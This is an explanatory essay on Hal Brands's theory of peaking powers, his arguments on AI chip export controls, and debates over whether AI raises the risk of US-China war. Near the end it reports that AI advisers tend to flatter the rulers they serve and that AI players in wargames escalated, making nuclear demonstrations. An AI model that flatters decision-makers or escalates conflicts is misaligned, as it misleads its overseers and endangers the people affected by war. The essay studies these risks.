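# Hal Brands on artificial intelligence, US-China rivalry and great-power war

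## Who is Hal Brands, and how does he explain great-power rivalry?

Hal Brands is an American historian of grand strategy, or how states match their means to their largest aims. He holds a chair named for Henry Kissinger at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). He is also a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank in Washington, and writes a column for Bloomberg Opinion. In 2025 and 2026 he wrote repeatedly about artificial intelligence and the contest between the United States and China. He had developed a theory of great-power rivalry before he turned to AI, and his views on AI are hard to follow without it.

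He has also served as special assistant to the secretary of defense for strategic planning, as a member of the secretary of state's Foreign Affairs Policy Board and as lead writer for a commission on national defense strategy, according to *Hal Brands*, his official biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. He is a member of the US-China commission, which advises Congress, and his term ends on December 31, 2026.

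His books include *Making the Unipolar Moment* (2016), on America's rise to sole superpower, *The Twilight Struggle* (2022), on the lessons of the Cold War, and *The Eurasian Century* (2025), on the fight to control Europe and Asia. His Bloomberg columns are for general and business readers. His longer essays in *Foreign Affairs* and *Foreign Policy* are for people who make or study policy, and edited volumes such as *The New Makers of Modern Strategy* and *Geopolitics of AI* (2026) are mainly for scholars and students. *Danger Zone: The Coming Conflict with China* (2022), which he wrote with the Tufts political scientist Michael Beckley, is meant for nearly all of these readers. Major Patrick Cunningham, who reviewed it for Air University, the US Air Force's college system, recommended it to officers, diplomats, executives and academics.

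### The peaking-power argument

Brands and Beckley dispute the popular idea of the "Thucydides Trap", Harvard political scientist Graham Allison's name for the danger of war when a rising state closes in on the leading one. They argue that a state that is still rising has strong reasons to wait. If China's leaders expect their country to be far stronger in 2050 than it is today, a war now would be a mistake, since they could fight later on better terms or get what they want without fighting.

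Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, an essay that previewed the book, describe a different route to war. A long boom pays for an army and a navy, raises what citizens expect and leaders want, and frightens the neighbors. Then growth slows, or the neighbors band together, or both. Leaders who promised greatness now struggle to keep the public content, and they can see that their rivals will soon be stronger than they are. But they still have the forces built during the boom, so the present looks like the best chance they will ever get, and a gamble that would have been foolish ten years earlier begins to seem reasonable. Brands and Beckley call a state in this position a peaking power.

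In an interview with the podcast Democracy Paradox, *Hal Brands Thinks China is a Declining Power* (2023), Brands said that he and Beckley studied countries over about 150 years that had grown significantly faster than the world average for at least seven years and then slowed significantly. He said every one of them became more aggressive.

"Aggressive" describes a wide range of behavior here. The United States of the 1890s built an ocean-going navy and took colonies. Tsarist Russia, in a slump at the turn of the century, sent around 170,000 soldiers into Manchuria and then lost a war with Japan. France, after its postwar boom ended in the 1970s, intervened militarily in Africa a dozen times over two decades. None of these was a world war, so the cases don't support reading "peaking powers lash out" as "peaking powers start great wars."

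### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

The warning rests mainly on two cases. The first is Germany, which grew rapidly after unification in 1871, overtook Britain in iron and steel, and built Europe's best army. Its conduct also pushed Britain, France and Russia together. By 1914 Russia was adding 470,000 men to its army and cutting the time it needed to mobilize, while Britain had announced that it would build two battleships for every German one. German planners thought they could win in 1914 but would be hopelessly outmatched by 1916 or 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, wanted to "defeat the enemy while we still stand a chance of victory".

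Japan's economy grew 6.1 percent a year from 1904 to 1919 but only 1.8 percent a year in the 1920s. Then the Depression shut its export markets. The army took over politics, seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded China in 1937. In July 1941 President Roosevelt cut off Japan's oil. As Brands told Democracy Paradox, Japan's leaders thought they had about a year of fuel left and knew that American rearmament would soon erase their lead in the Pacific. They attacked Pearl Harbor believing they would probably lose a long war.

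Brands is most troubled that both governments understood the odds fairly well and gambled anyway, because accepting a lesser place in a world run by others looked worse to them.

Japan fits the economic definition, but Germany's situation in 1914 was mainly one of encirclement and a shifting military balance. When Beckley later summarized his own study of economic slowdowns, he used interwar Germany and left out 1914. Andrew Latham, a professor at Macalester College, wrote in Responsible Statecraft's *What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* (2022) that scholars have many explanations of both wars, and that a good number have little to do with fear of decline. Brands and Beckley picked the one that suits their case and treated it as settled history. That weakens the analogy, though Moltke's words still support it.

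### Why the 2020s

Brands and Beckley think China has already peaked economically. Its official growth rate fell from 14 percent in 2007 to 6 percent in 2019, and they cite studies that put the true figure near 2 percent. They expect China to lose about 200 million working-age adults and gain about 200 million people over 65 between 2020 and 2050. Its neighbors are arming, and the United States has drawn other countries into groupings such as the Quad (with Japan, India and Australia) and AUKUS (with Britain and Australia).

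Brands argues that military power peaks later than economic power. He estimates that the Soviet economy peaked relative to the West around 1970, but Soviet military strength did not peak until the mid-1980s. He expects a similar lag in China, and said in 2023 that its forces would keep gaining on America's for at least eight or nine years. The Pentagon must also retire old ships and aircraft in the late 2020s, before their replacements arrive. Brands told Brent Crane (2022), in *Hal Brands On Navigating America's “Danger Zone” With China*, that many American and Taiwanese reforms would produce results only at the end of the decade or later, too late for a crisis in 2025 or 2027. He therefore calls the years up to 2030 the "danger zone", when China has its best chance of taking Taiwan. After that, he expects a long rivalry that is easier to manage.

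The Soviet Union is an awkward case for the theory, since it peaked and declined without attacking the West. Brands credits deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or bring losses greater than the gains. In July 1914 German leaders could still hope that Britain would stay out of a war. By 1983 American troops had been in Europe for decades, backed by a nuclear guarantee, so Soviet leaders could not hope that the United States would stay out. Brands adds that President Reagan paired the threat with reassurance, offering Moscow arms control and a place in the world economy if it changed its behavior. This produced a fair example of strategic stability, a condition in which no great power sees a gain in striking first or escalating a crisis. The theory is therefore less fatalistic than its summary suggests, because although a peaking power has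 a motive to gamble, its rivals can influence whether the gamble looks worth taking.

### Do China's leaders think they are peaking?

*Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet*, by Ryan Hass in China Leadership Monitor, challenges the weakest part of the argument. Hass, who handled China policy at the National Security Council from 2013 to 2017 and now directs the China center at the Brookings Institution, accepts most of the economic diagnosis. But a closing window of opportunity changes leaders' behavior only if they believe it is closing, and Hass finds no public evidence that China's leaders do. Xi Jinping told American executives in March 2024 that China had survived the "collapse theory" and would not peak because of a "peak theory" either. Officials and scholars whom Hass met privately in Beijing that May mostly thought that the West was declining and China gaining.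 Hass warns that if Americans assume otherwise, they may read every Chinese move as a prelude to war and respond in ways that make war more likely.

Beckley had already published the best available answer in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), an *International Security* article that examines every great power of the past 150 years whose fast growth gave way to a long slowdown. In his summary of that work, *The Dangers of Peak China*, Beckley (2023) reports that none of them mellowed and most cracked down at home while expanding abroad. How they expanded depended on circumstances. Japan used its army in the 1930s, when it faced closed markets, but relied on trade and diplomacy in the 1970s, when the world economy was open and its goods were in demand. Autocracies are more dangerous because their rulers and state firms share an interest in captive markets, and nobody can vote the rulers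 out. China is an autocracy and faces rising trade barriers. On the question of belief, Beckley points to Chinese government documents, elite statements, overseas contracts and military investments, which suggest to him that economic trouble at least partly drove China's expansion in the 2010s.

This answers half of Hass's objection. It shows that planners worry about slow growth and look for markets, but not that Xi thinks he must take Taiwan before 2030 or never. Xi's public confidence is weak evidence that he has no such fear. Evan Medeiros, another critic of the thesis, concedes in *The Delusion of Peak China* that Xi would be unlikely to share doubts about China's prospects even inside the party, for fear of inviting opposition. Historians can quote Moltke's own words but have nothing comparable from Xi's inner circle. For now, both camps are guessing about whether Xi believes China's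 time is running out, which the theory depends on.

M. Taylor Fravel of MIT had better evidence for a narrower criticism. Brands and Beckley describe expansion partly as a way of "making nationalism a crutch for a wounded regime", but Fravel (2023), in *The myth of Chinese diversionary war*, found little support for that idea in China's record since 1949. During and just after the famine of the Great Leap Forward, China settled boundary disputes with six neighbors. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, it mended relations across Asia. Fravel did find that Chinese leaders hit back hard when they thought outsiders were exploiting their weakness, as with India in 1962. These findings weaken the claim that China expands to distract its public, but not the argument about a closing window. They also suggest that outside pressure on a struggling China could provoke the attack it is meant to prevent.

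### The forecast since 2022

*Danger Zone* sketches a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's review. No invasion had happened by December 2026. But Brands and Beckley presented this as a scenario, and their main forecast runs until about 2030, so that forecast has neither failed nor come true.

They also made a milder prediction in 2021, that China would take greater risks and accept greater tensions without going on an all-out rampage across Asia. Beckley, who is assessing his own theory, told Tufts Now (2026) that China fits the pattern "extremely well". He cited its conduct in the Taiwan Strait, the South China Sea and on the Indian border, and its flood of subsidized exports. But in 2024 Hass listed moves in the other direction, including lower tensions with Vietnam and steadier relations with Australia, Japan and South Korea. A deeper problem is that if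 export subsidies and rammed fishing boats both count as a peaking power lashing out, it is hard to say what China could do, short of a general retreat, that would count against the theory.

The economic half has held up better. Beckley says China's debt is above 300 percent of GDP and still rising. *US-China power struggle*, a column in The Nightly, cites a survey in which 32 percent of Chinese aged 18 to 24 said they had no desire for children, up from 5 percent in 2012. It also notes growing Chinese confidence that America is the one in decline, which doesn't fit the idea of a desperate gamble. Beckley still calls China a massive threat, but he now allows for a calmer outcome. He says older and more indebted populations may have less appetite for military adventures, as in today's Japan and Germany.

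### Technology and the power to set rules

Brands and Beckley's argument already included AI in 2021. They expected a peaking China to try to dominate AI, quantum computing and 5G telecommunications, and to use that leverage "to bend states to its will". They expected it to perfect digital surveillance at home and sell the model to friendly autocrats. Brands told Crane that the danger zone is also when China is best placed to make big gains in technology, and that Taiwan matters partly because its factories make the world's most advanced chips.

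Their remedy, as Cunningham reports it, is for a coalition of allies to outcompete China and keep it from leading in these fields. One tool is export controls, which are government limits on selling technology abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Brands calls the American chip policy a form of containment and says Xi is "not 100% wrong" to describe it that way.

This is in tension with the rest of the theory. Brands and Beckley argue that encirclement and the loss of vital supplies pushed Japan to gamble in 1941, and chips are a vital supply. Beckley warns that the United States could choke China economically and provoke it over Taiwan while failing to deter it militarily. He wants to limit controls to a few critical sectors and put missiles and drones near Taiwan immediately. His position is coherent, but it depends on the weapons arriving before the economic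 pressure takes effect.

Brands accepts the risk because he believes that whoever leads in an era's key technologies tends to set its rules, a premise that runs through his later writing on AI. He told AEI's James Pethokoukis in late 2025 that Britain did so in the nineteenth century and America in the twentieth, and that the leader must also turn its inventions into broad economic gains. The premise does not depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, and Brands says he is not competent to judge whether AGI is feasible. He draws the tendency from two examples, and both countries had other advantages, including sea power and safety from invasion. Germany is a counterexample, because it overtook Britain in iron and steel, the heavy industry of the age, but had lost the First World War by 1918 and was in no position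 to set the rules.

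## Why does Brands think the United States could lose an AI race it is leading?

In July 2025 the American and Chinese governments published AI plans three days apart. Brands (2025) compared them in an August 12 Bloomberg column, *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*. He wrote that "the US currently has the lead, but its position is perilous", for two main reasons. China might get more use out of AI than the United States does, even with weaker models, and President Trump was "gutting policies that might hold Beijing back", above all the limits on selling advanced chips.

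The 23-page American plan aimed to speed up innovation by cutting regulation, build more data centers, and use export controls and other tools to strengthen the country's technological position. China's plan had 13 provisions and dealt mostly with diplomacy. In the column, which Asia Economy in Seoul republished as *Why the US Is Falling Behind in the AI Power Race*, Brands wrote that China had long ago made AI central to its industrial policy and now wanted to take charge of the norms under which other countries develop and use AI. He believes the leader in technology usually gets to write the rules, so in his view China was trying to write them before it had the lead.

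Brands accepted that the United States was ahead. American officials put the technological lead at up to two years, and he counted OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the best in the world, though Chinese firms such as DeepSeek were catching up quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described China as "trailing substantially" in a clip Ryan Hass played on the June 2026 Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI race*. Both assessments come from officials, who have reasons to make the lead sound comfortable.

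### China's strength in putting AI to use

Brands's first worry is diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, government and army, as distinct from its invention. He cited a *Foreign Affairs* article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, who reported that China had begun to bring robots and extreme automation into its factories on a large scale. The Chinese state also uses AI to tighten its control at home. Brands thinks authoritarian rule helps China here because Beijing can use private firms' inventions for its own purposes much more easily than Washington can.

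China is also spreading its technology and standards in developing countries through programs such as the Digital Silk Road. Its companies are strong in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. A startup in Nairobi, for example, can download one and retrain it for Swahili. The leading American firms mostly keep their parameters private and sell access. A Chinese model can therefore become the one that most businesses in a country build on, even if it ranks below the best American models. In the Bloomberg column, Brands treated this as a fast-growing foundation for China to win on market share and use.

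He said much the same to James Pethokoukis in his AEI interview of November 2025. American firms make most of the leading models, but he wasn't sure the country was doing as well at making AI useful across the economy or the armed forces. In a war over Taiwan, he said, AI could give commanders a better picture of the battlefield or coordinate swarms of small weapons. That takes drones as well as software, and he doubted that the United States could build enough drones right away. He was more hopeful about American prospects in a war three or four years away, provided that Washington worked with friendly countries such as Ukraine.

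Other analysts share the worry. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, says the contest may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* also warns that the United States could win the race to the frontier and still lose the broader contest to shape how the world uses AI.

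Brands's argument for why diffusion matters is stronger than his evidence that China is ahead in it. Factory robots are a Chinese strength, but manufacturers were installing them long before chatbots existed, and they are little evidence of whether Chinese offices, hospitals or ministries use AI better than American ones. Surveillance protects the regime but doesn't necessarily make the country richer. The Chinese government can direct its firms, but it can also hold them back, as it did when it cracked down on its biggest internet companies in 2020 and 2021. Brands offered no measure of diffusion for either country, so it is unclear whether he thinks China is already ahead, or by how much.

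The worry is also slightly at odds with his claim that China has peaked. China's shrinking workforce gives it an unusually strong reason to automate. If it succeeds, its decline will come later and be more gradual than he and Beckley predict.

### Data centers in the Gulf

In May 2025 Trump signed large agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to build data centers there and tie both countries to American AI. On the day he landed in Riyadh, he rescinded the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", a detailed set of Biden-era controls on chip exports, as Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) recounts.

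Brands called this a risky bet, though one that could bring large benefits. Chinese firms might get the newest chips through the Gulf, and Iran might attack the data centers with missiles and drones. Stricter licensing can limit who uses the chips, but Abu Dhabi would still be within Iran's range. Fifteen months later, Dent (2026) judged in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* that even a new round of American rules had left significant loopholes.

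### How chip controls are meant to work

The argument for export controls on AI is that limiting chips limits computing power, which in turn limits capability. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve its output, which takes an enormous number of calculations. How many a developer can carry out depends on the number of chips, their speed, the share of time they are in use, and how long the developer is willing to wait. With a tenth as many chips and all else equal, a three-month training run takes two and a half years.

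More computing power, in turn, tends to produce better models. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal, who runs the Council on Foreign Relations' program on digital policy, describes what developers call scaling laws, in which performance rises at predictable rates as models, datasets and computing power grow. Many leaders of the top labs expect these laws to keep holding. Segal notes that other researchers are more skeptical, and he expects progress to require new breakthroughs and different types of models. Much of this skepticism doesn't weaken the case for controls, because testing new types of models and serving finished ones to millions of people also require chips.

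Chips also make a good chokepoint because only a handful of firms can produce the best ones, and those firms depend heavily on American designs and tools. Customs officers can try to count hardware, whereas a model can cross a border as a file in seconds.

Such controls can only delay a country's progress. The country can still link up larger numbers of weaker chips, write more efficient software, smuggle chips, or rent computing power from a data center abroad. Brands claimed only that the controls cause delay, and he pointed out that Chinese companies themselves admit the controls have slowed them down.

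The effect of chip restrictions depends heavily on which chips they cover. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, three months after banning them. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the H20 is weaker than Nvidia's H100 for training but 20 percent faster at inference, the work of running a finished model. Newer models do more of their calculating while they answer, so a chip that is second-rate for training can be a good one for putting AI to use. Given Brands's worry about diffusion, selling the H20 is a more serious concession than its training performance suggests.

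### Trump's bargains over chips

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of trade talks with China over rare earth minerals. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Brands objected that this creates a perverse incentive, since the government now earns more when China buys more. He also said Trump had shelved plans to strengthen and update the controls because he wanted a trade deal. Brands cited Ben Buchanan, a former National Security Council official, who warned that Trump was giving China access to chips it needs for cyberwarfare and drone attacks.

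Three months later Brands told AEI why he thought this kept happening. He said Trump would obviously prefer America to be the AI superpower. But Trump is looking for a deal with China and cares intensely about the trade balance, so he tends to "overvalue things like Chinese purchases of soybeans". According to Brands, many of the export controls of Trump's first term were bargaining chips, which means he might trade them away at any time.

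Brands did find some good news in November 2025. At a summit with Xi in South Korea, Trump had backed away from the most aggressive proposals to loosen the rules. But in December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip.

### The case for selling

Trump's aides argue that chip sales strengthen the American lead by extending the country's influence and market share. The argument has some merit. Programmers who have built their software around Nvidia's chips find it expensive to switch, the revenue helps pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips, and every order Nvidia wins is money that Huawei, its main Chinese rival, doesn't get. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, takes a similar view. It treats innovation and global adoption as the two deciding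 factors in the contest, and opposes heavy-handed attempts to slow China down.

Brands thinks this is wrong in China's case. The idea that chip sales will keep the Chinese "hooked on our technology" and stop them from developing their own is "sort of laughable if you look at the trajectory of Chinese industrial policy", he told Pethokoukis. Beijing has spent 15 years trying to replace foreign technology and won't stop just because Nvidia is allowed to ship more of it. He also suspects that some people who make the argument stand to profit from it.

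Brands is surely right about Beijing's intentions, but many Chinese companies would rather buy Nvidia's chips and order from Huawei only when they can't. Those orders help Huawei if it has manufacturing capacity to spare. If it already sells every advanced chip it can make, they do little for it in the next few years.

The adoption argument is stronger for chip sales to third countries than for sales to China. Selling chips to Brazil puts Brazilian firms on American hardware, but selling them to a Chinese lab helps it build open-weight models that Brazilian firms may adopt instead of American ones. So someone who cares mainly about worldwide adoption could still agree with Brands about sales to China while disagreeing with him about the Gulf.

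A more troublesome objection comes from Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. Rhodium's analysts think China concentrates on deploying AI, and on cheap open-weight models that come close to the best, because it recognizes its constraints, which are largely due to American export controls. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives a similar explanation, with Beijing's policy priorities as a second cause. If they are right, the controls Brands wants to defend helped produce the Chinese strategy that alarms him. His best reply would be that a China with plentiful chips would have pursued both frontier models and widespread deployment. That is plausible, but he doesn't make the argument in the column, where strong controls appear to have no such drawback.

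### The 2026 rule on remote access

The export controls that Brands defended in 2025 had a gap. They restricted shipping chips to China, but Chinese labs could still use the same chips over the internet in data centers in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a rule that it said would keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

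The rule took effect on November 19. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Much of the rule's effect will depend on how officials interpret "significant." The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. And it gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip from a designer without US approval falls outside the controls.

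The rule complicates Brands's verdict on Trump. In 2025 Brands said Trump was dismantling the controls, and the H200 decision supported that view. Eleven months after that decision, the administration made what Dent calls the most serious effort to close the loopholes, and BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Trump's policy now combines sales of strong chips to approved buyers inside China with tighter limits on renting them outside the country. Brands's account of Trump as a bargainer fits this record better than his charge that Trump is giving up the controls.

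### Is it a race at all?

American officials talk about AI as a contest that somebody will win. "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in another clip that Hass played. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to the period after ChatGPT's release, when key members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI. People in policy circles came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. To anyone who believed this, slowing China by restricting its access to chips was the obvious strategy.

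Critics reject this view of the race. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, called it "complete BS" that America must run as fast as possible or see authoritarian AI win. A milder objection is that the two countries are pursuing different things. American labs concentrate on the most capable models and Chinese firms on cheap ones that many people can use, so it may not make much sense to ask which country is ahead.

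Brands accepts much of the milder version. In the 2025 column he warned against imagining a finish line that one country crosses first, and he told Pethokoukis that "there are multiple AI races going on", one toward AGI and another to apply AI at scale in the economy and the defense industry. His definition of the AI race, "the competition to reach and exploit breakthroughs in artificial intelligence", covers both. He still regards them together as a contest between great powers. He returned to that contest in October 2026 in *AI Is Redrawing the Map of the US-China Rivalry*, a column AEI lists among his commentary.

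Whether the concession matters depends on the first-mover advantage, which is the lasting benefit, if any, of reaching a technology before rivals do. Brands's example is the atomic bomb, which gave the first country to build it a significant military advantage. But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. If AI models spread as quickly, being first brings a few years of profit, and the country that uses AI best comes out ahead. If the leading models can speed up research on their successors, a lead could grow, and the frontier would matter far more than robots or market share. Brands leaves this question open and wants the United States to lead in both invention and use.

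That is prudent, but it leaves the meaning of "losing" unclear. In Brands's account, the United States could keep the best models for decades and still lose if Chinese models ran most of the world's factories and government offices. He doesn't say how large a market share or productivity gap would count as defeat.

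## Does Brands think AI makes war between great powers more likely?

Brands mostly does not think AI makes great-power war more likely, provided that the United States stays ahead. In his AEI interview, he said that many doomsday scenarios about AGI, in which crises and autonomous weapons lead to runaway escalation, come from "a faulty understanding of how international politics work" and often from a misreading of the Cold War. He wants governments to take these scenarios seriously but still compete. If there is even a modest chance that AI will bring economic and military benefits, he thinks Americans should study it as a tool of national power as hard as they once studied nuclear weapons, because "others are going to move, even if we don't."

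Brands returned to the question in *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), which he edited and for which he wrote the introduction and conclusion. He writes that ideas about stability inherited from the Cold War "conceal strategic traps" and that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage", as quoted in Amer Alnajar's review for the *Journal of Peace Research*.

### Advantage instead of balance

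The most important of those inherited ideas is mutual vulnerability. In the later Cold War, each superpower could suffer a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither had anything to gain by striking first. Many strategists concluded that this balance kept the peace, and that a country trying to escape its own vulnerability, for instance with missile defenses, made war more likely. The two governments wrote part of this idea into a 1972 treaty that strictly limited such defenses.

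Alnajar doesn't list the traps Brands sees, but his remark about others moving suggests one. If Washington held back to preserve an even balance in AI and Beijing kept going, China would take the lead. A nuclear balance was also easier to maintain, because a country with enough warheads to retaliate lost little by having fewer than its rival, and satellites could count missile silos. Nobody knows how much AI would be enough or how to measure it.

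An American advantage would keep the peace through ordinary deterrence, since Chinese leaders who expect to lose a war over Taiwan are unlikely to start one. The argument also depends on who holds the advantage. Brands told AEI that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are trying to revise the balance of power in their regions, while the United States built an order that suits it and so has less reason to attack anyone. But in the same interview he said the Trump administration sometimes leans toward a "predatory concept of American power", and mentioned Trump's talk of taking the Panama Canal and Greenland. He called this dangerous rhetoric for now. If it became policy, American advantage would seem much less likely to keep the peace.

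A country that leads in AI can frighten its rivals even if it behaves well. Advocates of racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, say it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that, if they are right, China would rationally see an American project to build it as a threat to China's existence. Superintelligence might, for example, disable China's nuclear forces through cyberattacks, leaving China unable to retaliate.

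An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, shares Brands's premise that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to AI but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that in a winner-takes-all contest, building more chips and bigger models only "accelerates the timeline to the crash." So rejecting the Cold War analogy isn't enough to support Brands's conclusion. He also needs a reason to think that Beijing would accept an American lead rather than fight to prevent it.

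### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known rival proposal aims to deter bids for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set out Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival's attempt to build a vastly more powerful AI, because the rival might use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling training runs to physically damaging data centers.

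Under MAIM, each government knows that a dash for dominance would bring sabotage, so it doesn't try, and its rivals have no cause to strike first. Brands would support two other parts of the proposal, keeping advanced chips from spreading uncontrolled and making sure that rivals don't reach superintelligence first. But if the United States pulled far enough ahead to satisfy him, China would, according to MAIM, attack American data centers.

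In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr finds the threat hard to believe. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence quickly could also block the strike, so the threat might encourage it to move faster. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that the two sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity and could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

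The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, which is more favorable to MAIM, says the strategy requires clearly communicated thresholds for escalation, transparency into data centers, and sites away from civilians. The thresholds look hardest to arrange. Governments can agree on what counts as a nuclear test, but the threat from a training run depends on what the finished model can do, which even its developers may not know in advance.

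Bombing a building is also a large step up from sabotaging a training run. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told The Record that participants in her games respond to cyberattacks completely differently from physical ones. If that holds for AI, MAIM's supporters can't assume that a government will treat sabotage and bombing as milder and stronger versions of the same warning.

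RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a one-time Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the United States and China each choose whether to cooperate or sabotage without knowing the other's choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each economy grows by 4 points if both cooperate and by 2 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur grows by 5 and its victim by 1. Each country then does better by sabotaging, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if the other cooperates and 2 instead of 1 if the other sabotages. Both therefore end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

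In the RAND model, too, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though cooperation would produce the most growth. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of preemptive strikes made things worse. Repeated play did too, which is more surprising because players who will meet again can punish cheating and often cooperate more. This is a problem for MAIM because it relies on the threat of sabotage being enough, while governments in the model carry out the sabotage.

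### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single breakthrough lets one country disarm another. He also expects many of the gains to take years, because scientists have to test discoveries and factories have to make things. He worries more about a run of smaller disasters that bombing China's data centers would do little to prevent, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system causing harm by itself.

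Under Mazarr's plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Washington would also gather much better intelligence on AI progress abroad and keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind. Most importantly, the United States would make itself resilient by dispersing, concealing and defending its AI infrastructure, adding backups, and preparing the rest of society to keep working through an attack. A first strike would then fail to stop the American program, and the attacker would still face retaliation. He thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace depended on each side's ability to hit back after an attack, and a standing threat to strike first would have undermined that peace.

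The invented numbers above show why this might work. Suppose hardening and backups cut the lone saboteur's result from 5 to 3 and raise the victim's from 1 to 3. Each side now does better by cooperating whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 3 instead of 2 if the other sabotages. Real governments don't know their payoffs, but resilience does make cooperation more attractive, and it doesn't require the two sides to trust each other.

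Mazarr's promises require trust, and he admits that Washington and Beijing have too little of it for pledges to solve the problem. Reassurance also conflicts somewhat with concealment, because hiding data centers from Chinese missiles makes it harder for Chinese analysts to see what happens inside them. The greatest risk is that he is wrong to expect gradual progress, or that leaders think he is. Mazarr says perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. If AI began to speed up its own development, the pressure to strike would return.

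Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose a similar approach, which they call "AGI Rideout". They would develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces and make the American AI industry harder to disrupt, but they say this is not a strategy for winning the race. Brands differs from these writers mainly in wanting the United States to be ahead. Mazarr wants America "staying even in AI progress" and would accept a tie as long as neither side could gain from an attack.

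### Fear, anger and overconfidence

In her chapter of Brands's book, Schneider reviews experiments and wargames, including her own, and concludes that "fear is far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence" (quoted by Alnajar). Preemption here means striking first because an opponent's attack or decisive gain seems imminent.

She describes one of her games in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, an essay for The Insider. The players were on the brink of nuclear war, with no clear way to calm the crisis or defeat the enemy. They then received a new cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command and communications. They were told that nobody knew how far its effects would reach or how long they would last. Players disregarded this uncertainty and used the weapon, hoping to escape the crisis. Because they tended to overestimate the weapon, first strikes on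 nuclear arsenals became more likely. Players who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most likely to use the weapon and to attack those arsenals.

This partly supports Brands. If fear seldom leads to preemption, an American lead that frightens China is less dangerous than AI Frontiers or the supporters of MAIM think. But the country with the new weapon overreached, and in the future Brands prefers, the United States would have that weapon. Schneider thinks new commanders-in-chief with little military experience may be especially ready to believe an AI system that predicts an easy victory.

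Brands also worries about dictatorships. Rulers who distrust their generals may hand decisions to AI systems, which tend to flatter the people they serve. An autocrat could even build a machine to launch nuclear weapons if his officers refused. This gives Brands another reason to want democracies to lead in AI, although a Chinese ruler with an overconfident AI adviser might attack whether or not China was behind.

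Schneider's finding fits poorly with Brands's older theory. Brands explains 1914 largely through German leaders' fear that time was against them, while Schneider points to Kaiser Wilhelm's belief that new technology would let him win a war whose costs he badly underestimated. The two explanations are compatible, because Moltke feared that Germany would be in a weaker position by 1917 and also thought it could win in 1914. A peaking power must both fear decline and believe it can win before it risks war. Wargames are also better at testing confidence in victory than fear of decline, since players can become overconfident within a few hours but can't easily feel twenty years of national decline.

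It is less clear how AI systems themselves behave in a crisis. Schneider cites wargames in which AI players tended to escalate. League and Dawson (2026) expected the same in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, where AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. Over several turns, the players made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then raised the stakes by giving one side tactical nuclear weapons. As the question in their title implies, nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from, so it is hard either to say that autonomous systems will start wars or to dismiss the idea as a misreading of the Cold War.

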